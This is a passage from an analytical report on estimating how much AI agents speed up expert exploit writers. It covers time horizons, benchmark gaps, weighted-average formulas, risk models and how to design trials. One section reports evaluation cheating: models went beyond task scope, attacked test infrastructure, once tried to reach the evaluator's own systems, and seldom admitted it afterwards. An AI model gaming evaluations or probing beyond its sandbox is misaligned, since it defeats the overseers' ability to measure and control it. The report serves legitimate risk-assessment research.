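The strong agents' way of reading code is less suited to large programs. They read nearly all of a program once, jumping from function to function, and seldom went back. On the message program, 8 percent of a typical agent's function views were repeats, compared with 86 percent of a typical person's. Doria and colleagues call this greedy fetching. It works while everything the agent has read fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They converted 4,000 real programs from compiled form into something closer to source code and measured the length. Even a window of a million tokens was too small for 1.9 percent of Linux system programs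 and 39.1 percent of Windows applications. V8 has millions of lines and would exceed that window many times over.

An agent also may not understand a program just because it fits in the context window, and the researchers did not test understanding on the 4,000. The agents may have seen the two test programs before, because the source code was public before the developers of some of the models finished collecting training data. An expert's sense of where to look and what to come back to is therefore probably worth much more on a large application than it was in this experiment.

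### How fast agents are improving

Both of these comparisons are snapshots, but time horizons show a trend. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes alone at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses an 80 percent success rate and self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

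In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, which is not quite a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software tasks.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an independent estimate with a slightly longer doubling time, 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made the estimate working with ten security professionals and 291 tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, but at a 50 percent success rate, so these horizons aren't comparable with AISI's.

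All these numbers depend on how many tokens the evaluators let a model use. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. When Lyptus Research raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60 percent steeper with the higher limit. If the doubling time was still 4.7 months with the lower limit, it was about three months with the higher one.

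The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. Just over a third of the task times came from timed completions by experts, and the rest were estimates. Mythos Preview had also solved the six longest tasks every time, so the results don't show at what length it would start to fail.

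There appears to be no published cyber horizon for the models of late 2026. The newest evidence comes from a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must break into from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had planted weak points for models to find in an earlier range, but not in Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

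### Why a horizon is not a speed multiple

A horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a 14-hour horizon isn't a measure of how much time an expert saves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it also isn't the time an agent can work unattended. It doesn't include how long the agent takes or the human time spent on instructions and checks, and the speed multiple depends heavily on that human time.

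An agent with an 80 percent horizon of two hours fails at 20 percent of tasks that take an expert two hours by hand. The expert then does the failed tasks by hand, which adds an average of 24 minutes across all the tasks.

| Human time to instruct the agent and check its work | Expected human time | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 34 minutes | 3.5 |
| 45 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.7 |
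| 110 minutes | 134 minutes | 0.9 |

So the same horizon is compatible with a large speedup and with a slowdown.

How much an agent helps also depends on the length of the expert's jobs. An expert whose jobs can't be broken into pieces shorter than a week may notice nothing when the horizon rises from one hour to two, but a few doublings later the agent can suddenly do most of the work. Steady growth in horizons could therefore produce years of small gains followed by a very large one, though experts who can divide their work would see a smoother change. The work that agents can't do also limits the speedup. If an agent takes over 80 hours of a 100-hour project and the other 20 hours of work take as long as before, the project can't become more than five times as fast.

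Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The analysis didn't cover hacking tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that each doubling of the horizon on those tasks gives experts the same benefit.

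The people who set the human times may also be slower than the expert in question. AISI's experts worked on exercises, while a specialist who has studied one browser for years may do in one hour what takes another professional five. Giving the agent a task within its five-hour horizon would then save that specialist at most an hour.

Finally, an agent's running time and the expert's working time can be very different. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours. If a skilled team could have done it in 20 hours, the older model was slower than the team, yet no human had to work on the attack at all. An attacker racing to use a flaw before the victim repairs it cares about the running time. For one with a long list of targets and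 a few skilled staff, the working time matters more. (Nobody has reported how long human attackers would take. Thesis9 notes that some coverage compared the fastest run, just over five hours, with five months of human work, but AISI spent those months building the network, not breaking into it.)

### When benchmarks and speedups disagreed

Results from early 2025 suggest that how well a model works alone is a poor guide to how much it speeds people up. Models did well on coding benchmarks, and in METR's preliminary tests they could often write the core of a fix without help. Yet developers took 19 percent longer when they had access to the same generation of models.

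These results are compatible because a benchmark typically counts a fix as successful if the program passes its tests, while METR's developers also had to make their fixes meet their projects' standards. In terms of the table above, the human time per attempt for them was a large share of the time the whole job took by hand.

An expert hacker faces a similar gap when a benchmark checks for less than the attacker needs, for example if it accepts exploits that work only with defences off. The gap should be much smaller when the attacker needs exactly what the benchmark checks, such as a working exploit for a known flaw in software the attacker can run on their own computer. This is an inference, since no study has measured both an expert's speedup and an agent's score on the same exploit tasks.

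A high score can also depend on which flaws the benchmark uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws from public write-ups, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, 39 percent is probably the better guide for an expert working on a flaw that nobody has written about yet.

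### What the agent tests leave out

One reason to doubt the agent results is that the test systems are easier to attack than real ones. AISI describes its earlier ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a way in. Zero Energy is harder, but it has no cloud systems, no real users, and no security team to notice an attack and respond. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, so an attacker using the public version would get less help.

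Other tests suggest that AI models are weak at avoiding detection. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra challenges that each covered one skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 percent with Sol to 100 percent with Astra, while average success in avoiding detection only rose from 51 to 52 percent. Astra also didn't successfully attack any fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily conflict with its success on Zero Energy, which follows many standard security practices, because the two organizations may have meant different things by a hardened system and Zero Energy's setup error gave the model a head start.

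The evaluators largely agree with this criticism. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and fight back, though such tests would cost more and the results would depend on the defenders' skill. But test results can also be too low. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of Zero Energy as "a floor, not a ceiling", and AISI found that scores on its hacking tasks kept rising as it allowed more computing power.

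Cheating, which AISI found in all its cyber capability evaluations, is a second reason for doubt. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules, such as looking up the solution online or attacking the computer that runs the test. All five models it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

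This casts less doubt on the published scores than it seems to, because AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. Its staff also read the records of each evaluation before publishing, and as far as they know, no cheating has inflated a published result. They can't rule out undetected cheating, though, and cheating has already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

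A model that cheats on a test by breaking into the wrong computer has still shown an attacker that it can break into computers, while finding a published solution is no evidence that it can attack new targets. But an expert who needs to stay hidden can't safely leave an agent alone if it might attack the wrong computer. A configuration error had made one test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. If experts have to watch their agents for behaviour like that, they lose much of the time they hoped to save.

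The tests may also not measure the hardest expert work at all, such as choosing which program to study or inventing a technique when the known ones fail, because most start from a task that somebody has already judged worth setting. Zero Energy weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The models found a route even though AISI had not planted one, but a small company network is far less scrutinized than a major browser.

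Real attacks so far fit the sceptical view. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency thinks AI has made attackers faster and more persistent and let them attack more targets, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. That looks more like an increase in routine attacks than a change in what the best attackers can do. But many of these attackers use cheap open models, which AISI estimated in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The most skilled attackers are also the least likely to appear in an agency's incident reports.

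### Which evidence suits which expert task

Developer trials are still informative when the expert has to stay involved throughout, such as when a specialist looks for a subtle flaw in a program they have studied for years, or a team maintains attack tools that other people rely on. These experts are in much the same position as METR's developers, so the right comparison is still between a person with AI and the same person without it, provided the AI tools are recent.

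Agent tests are better evidence than assistance trials for jobs that an expert can hand over and check with a quick test. These include turning a known flaw into an exploit on the attacker's own copy of the software, and checking many ordinary programs for exploitable flaws. They probably also include explaining a small compiled program, although the expert has to check the explanation by reading it or running the program. For these jobs, an assistance trial measures hours that the expert no longer needs to work. Agent tests show which jobs an expert could hand over, but calculating a speed multiple would also require recording how long experts spend instructing the agents and checking their results.

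Neither the trials with developers nor the tests of AI agents are much use for assessing operations inside a network that people are actively defending. Developers have no opponent trying to catch them, and the main agent tests have so far not included defenders.

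## How can developer results be turned into an estimate for expert hackers?

Most exploit writers do some work that they stay involved in throughout and some that they could hand to an agent. Developer trials are the nearest evidence for the first kind. To get one figure for all the work, a risk assessor can divide it into types of task, find a time ratio for each type and take a weighted average. The result depends mostly on a ratio that nobody has measured.

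### Reweighting a trial

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the patients in a trial differ from the patients doctors want to treat. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) explains that a trial's average effect will probably be wrong for a population with a different mix of effect modifiers, meaning characteristics that change how much the treatment helps. Familiarity with the code seems to be an effect modifier for AI tools, so METR's first trial could be right about maintainers and still give the wrong average for people who rarely work on the same program twice.

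One remedy is to estimate the effect separately for each type of task, then weight the results to match the target group's work:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the time ratio for task type $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of time the target group spends on that type when working without AI. The overall speed multiple is $1/R$.

Suppose an exploit writer spends 20 percent of their unaided time on code they know well. The other 80 percent goes on unfamiliar programs, where a quick test shows whether a result works. For the familiar code, the assessor can use the ratio of 1.19 from METR's first trial. No trial has measured the other ratio for expert hackers. The 0.44 from the Copilot experiment is tempting, because that task also started from nothing familiar and ended with an automatic test. It gives

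$$0.2 \times 1.19 + 0.8 \times 0.44 = 0.59$$

which is a speed multiple of about 1.7. If AI instead makes no difference to the unfamiliar work, its ratio is 1.0, the total is 1.04 and the multiple is about 0.96. The same expert is either much faster with AI or slightly slower, depending entirely on the assumption about the unfamiliar work.

(The average has to be of time ratios. Averaging the speed multiples, 0.84 and 2.27, would give 2.0, which is correct only if the 20 and 80 percent are shares of the time spent working *with* AI.)

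The table shows the speed multiple for other assumptions. The 0.79 is the adjusted estimate for Google's engineers, and the 0.1 is an invented figure for work that an agent does almost entirely by itself.

| Share of unaided time on familiar code | Other work: 0.1 | Other work: 0.44 | Other work: 0.79 | Other work: 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
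| 50% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The share of familiar code also matters, but an assessor could estimate it reasonably well by asking experts how they spend their time. Updating the METR ratio to the 0.82 that METR later measured for returning developers changes the two answers in the example to 1.9 and 1.04, but the gap between them is as wide as before.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Even if the Copilot result carried over perfectly to exploit writing, the expert's multiple could range from 1.15 to 3.1 within that result's confidence interval. The multiple would vary only from 1.6 to 1.8 across the confidence interval for METR's 1.19.

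### What reweighting assumes

*Extending Inferences from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2024), a review of these methods in medicine, explains that researchers need data on the relevant characteristics of people in the target population. They must also assume that people in the trial and people in the target population with the same characteristics would have the same outcomes, both with the treatment and without it.

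Neither condition holds for expert hackers at present. There appears to be no public record of how exploit writers divide their time. The assumption about outcomes implies that a maintainer and an exploit writer who know their code equally well gain equally from AI. That is plausible when both are reading source code to understand it, but less plausible when the maintainer's work has to satisfy a reviewer and the exploit only has to pass a test.

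Reweighting also can't produce an estimate for tasks that METR's trial left out, such as working from compiled code or spending a month looking for a flaw that might not exist. The example therefore used a ratio from a different experiment, which measured freelance programmers using a much older tool. Applying that ratio to hackers is a guess.

The calculation is still worth doing because it shows where assessors disagree. Two assessors who argue for 1.7 and 0.96 may disagree only about the ratio for unfamiliar, easily checked work, which an experiment could measure.

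### From one stage to a whole operation

A faster exploit writer speeds up an attack by less than the exploit work itself, because the other stages take as long as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 to describe computers, gives the size of the effect. If a stage takes up a share $f$ of the original time and becomes $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed multiple} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

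This is the reweighting formula with a time ratio of 1 for all the other stages. If exploit writing is 30 percent of an operation and becomes three times as fast, the whole operation becomes 1/(0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25 times as fast. Even if exploit writing took no time, the operation would be only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast.

The law also makes the uncertainty about the expert matter less. If exploit writing takes the same 30 percent share of the time, a speedup between 0.96 and 1.7 on that task becomes a speedup between 0.99 and 1.14 for the whole operation.

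The ceiling of 1.43 applies only if AI doesn't change how long the other stages take. If AI also cuts their time by a fifth, the operation takes 0.56 + 0.1 = 0.66 of its original time, a multiple of 1.5. An assessor who has evidence about the other stages should use the general formula, with a separate ratio for each stage.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the same people do all the stages in turn, but a criminal group may have one exploit writer and a separate team that breaks into networks. Suppose each operation needs a new exploit, the writer produces four a year, and the team could handle ten operations. If the writer becomes three times as fast, the group has twelve exploits and can run ten operations instead of four, or 2.5 times as many, although each operation still takes nearly as much work as before. Speeding up a stage can therefore increase output by much more than the law implies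 when the rest of the group is waiting for that stage.

### Where the figure enters a risk estimate

Murray and colleagues, whose expert panel estimated the effects of AI on ransomware, calculate the expected damage from a type of attack each year as a product of four factors:

$$\text{risk} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

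They built nine such models of attackers ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a leading state's espionage unit. An attacker has to complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the method, SaferAI explains that the method counts actors and attempts separately because AI may enable more people to attack or enable existing attackers to attack more often.

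Saving time mainly affects the number of attempts. If operations become 1.25 times as fast and attackers use all the time they save to run more of them, attempts rise by 25 percent, and so does the risk. If AI instead raises the chance of getting through one necessary step from 50 to 75 percent and changes nothing else, the risk rises by 50 percent. A developer trial that measures only completion time can't detect this kind of increase in the chance of success.

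Murray and colleagues compare the factors by taking the logarithm of each one's increase, which turns the product into a sum. The next table shows this calculation for an invented case in which total risk becomes 2.9 times as large.

| Factor | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.5 | 38% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.25 | 21% |
| Chance of success | 1.4 | 32% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 9% |

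In the nine models, the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor to the added risk. The reasons included a greater risk of police detection and a shortage of infrastructure for running more attacks. However, language models standing in for experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine, so this is weak evidence about real attackers. If this finding is right, even a perfectly measured speed multiple for expert hackers would account for only a minor part of the added risk.

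The factors can also affect one another. In a comment on SaferAI's post, a reader named Fabien objects that the number of attacks could rise very steeply once they become profitable enough, while defenders who are losing money will invest in better protection. SaferAI agrees that such effects exist and acknowledges that its models treat the factors as independent and the defences as fixed. A time saving could bring in new attackers, which would raise the risk by more than 25 percent, or it could lead defenders to invest more in protection, which would make each attempt less likely to succeed. It might also help an expert finish an exploit before the software's makers fix the flaw, which would raise the chance of success.

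### Attacks that were out of reach

A speed multiple is little help in estimating attacks that nobody in a group could carry out before. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. They assume this doesn't happen today, so the numbers of actors and attempts both start at zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the assessor has to estimate the new numbers from scratch.

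*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organization GovAI, deals with a less extreme case. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The report identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which work on widely used software without any action by the victim and give the attacker extensive control. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop such exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional harm a year.

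In that scenario, AI increases the number of people who can write an elite exploit. Even if a trial found that AI makes today's elite exploit writers only 1.2 times as fast, the scenario could still come true if AI brought others up to their level. The GovAI figure has weaknesses, since it rests partly on a pilot survey GovAI ran in 2025, before Claude Mythos appeared. But it shows why an assessor shouldn't treat a small speedup among experts as evidence of a small risk.

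### What a direct trial should borrow

The missing ratios could come from a trial of professional exploit writers. Murray and colleagues prefer controlled studies of attacks with and without AI to expert judgement, but note that such studies are expensive and sometimes infeasible, since nobody can recruit a state's best hackers to attack real espionage targets. A trial would have to use security professionals and practice systems instead. METR's post on the lessons of a large biology trial calls for researchers to start piloting study designs for experts now. METR expects trials of experts to be harder than trials of novices, partly because success at new research is difficult to define. Exploit writing may be one of the easier places to start, because a test can often show whether an exploit works, though this is an inference.

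**Tasks.** As in METR's first trial, researchers should define each task before randomly deciding whether the expert can use AI. But the experts shouldn't choose all the tasks themselves, because they may withhold ones they would hate to do without AI. METR is considering a return to tasks that researchers set. People would then work on unfamiliar code, so the trial wouldn't show how much AI helps a specialist who has studied one browser for years. Researchers could reduce this problem by matching some tasks to each expert's specialism and asking whether the expert has seen the flaw before.

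The tasks should include understanding a compiled program, searching for a flaw within a time limit and turning a known flaw into an exploit, and each should have a separate result. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed often worried about realism. One, who was running a cybersecurity study, said of unrealistic tasks, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that a study that finds no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on routes it didn't test. They suggested that organizations share libraries of tasks, and that studies measure progress on parts of a task as well as overall success.

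Each expert should do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR is considering a design that instead assigns each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. The loss of precision would be especially serious for exploit writers, because there are few of them and they probably differ enormously in skill.

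Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that substitutes for real attackers have different motives and constraints. Skill at using AI also affects the results. One practitioner expected that someone who had never used AI would gain little from it now but might gain a good deal after six months of learning. A trial should therefore record each expert's experience with agents and offer training beforehand.

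METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments, and possibly higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. A specialist who wouldn't give up AI for half of the next three months might give it up for half of one well-paid week. Supervising the sessions would also make it harder for participants to use AI when they aren't allowed to. To deal with such cheating, practitioners suggest restricting laptops, blocking websites, and letting participants admit to it after the study without losing their pay.

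Researchers should record the expert's active working time, which the weighted average uses, along with the total time to finish the task and the agent's running time. Screen recordings would help separate the three when the expert works on a second task while an agent runs. The analysis should include attempts that fail or run out of time, since AI may change who finishes.

Before random assignment, each expert should forecast how long the task will take with and without AI. Adjusting for these forecasts would make the estimate more precise, as it did for Becker and colleagues. The forecasts would also show whether exploit writers have the same perception gap as developers. Forecasts from outsiders are useful too. METR reports that the biology trial's result surprised most specialists and skilled forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk.

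### Which AI, and compared with what?

The experts should have a current agent that can run commands, and it should stay the same throughout the trial. One of the practitioners found that a supposedly unchanged model began to refuse more requests partway through a project. Paskov and colleagues propose that AI companies guarantee researchers access to versions that won't change. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything an AI is capable of, so a trial meant to supply numbers for their models would need a version of the AI without the safeguards that make it refuse requests.

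The comparison condition is hard to choose because programmers and hackers have long used tools with some AI in them. One practitioner pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so a measured effect is always relative to some earlier technology. For a risk estimate like SaferAI's, the comparison should be with no useful AI, because that is the risk model's baseline. A trial that gave everyone AI and compared a new model with an old one would be easier to recruit for, but its result would need a different baseline.

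A third condition, in which an agent attempts the same tasks alone, would need no extra participants. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, researchers ran four autonomous agents on the challenges from the live contest, and the agents beat most of the human teams, reaching second place overall. Comparing agents working alone with agents working with experts would show how much the experts add and which tasks still benefit from them.

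### How large would it have to be?

METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent more time with AI. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many tasks, or nearly a thousand.

A trial that only had to detect a large effect could be much smaller. The next table gives the number of tasks needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given speed multiple, calculated from METR's interval. The last two columns use the stricter threshold of p < 0.005, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. (METR's slowdown has a p-value of about 0.03 by a rough calculation, so it would miss that threshold.) The last column also assumes that exploit tasks vary twice as much as developers' tasks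 on a logarithmic scale after adjusting for forecasts.

| True speed multiple | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005, twice the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 240 | 410 | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 70 | 120 | 490 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 170 |

These numbers are calculated as if every task were independent, so they are too low if a few experts complete most of the tasks and the researchers want a result that applies to other experts. They are also only for measuring an average effect. Under the guidelines, researchers should plan in advance for comparisons between subgroups, which require more tasks. To show that AI helps 1.5 times as much with known flaws as with compiled programs, a trial would need about four times as many tasks as it would to show an average multiple of 1.5.

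At an invented rate of $300 an hour, paying experts to do 490 tasks would cost about $1.2 million if each task took a working day. That is much more than SaferAI's expert panel, which cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks for one scenario, but similar to the biology trial, which cost $1.9 million and ran for eight weeks with 153 novices. METR's post argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials well, since the biology trial took four people more than a year.

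The guidelines also include a template for stating a trial's result. It names the people, the tasks, the AI, the comparison and the period. For METR's trial, the statement would be that access to early-2025 AI increased the time 16 experienced developers took on their own projects by 19 percent, compared with no AI, and that any broader claim needs more evidence. A result for exploit writers would need equally narrow wording. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, but the template would at least make it obvious when someone applies a figure to a different job.

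Any result would also age quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR's post proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. Researchers could also repeat the agent-only condition on every new model without recruiting anyone. If experts saved the most time on the tasks that agents could do alone, assessors could use the agents' new scores to update the experts' time ratios between trials.
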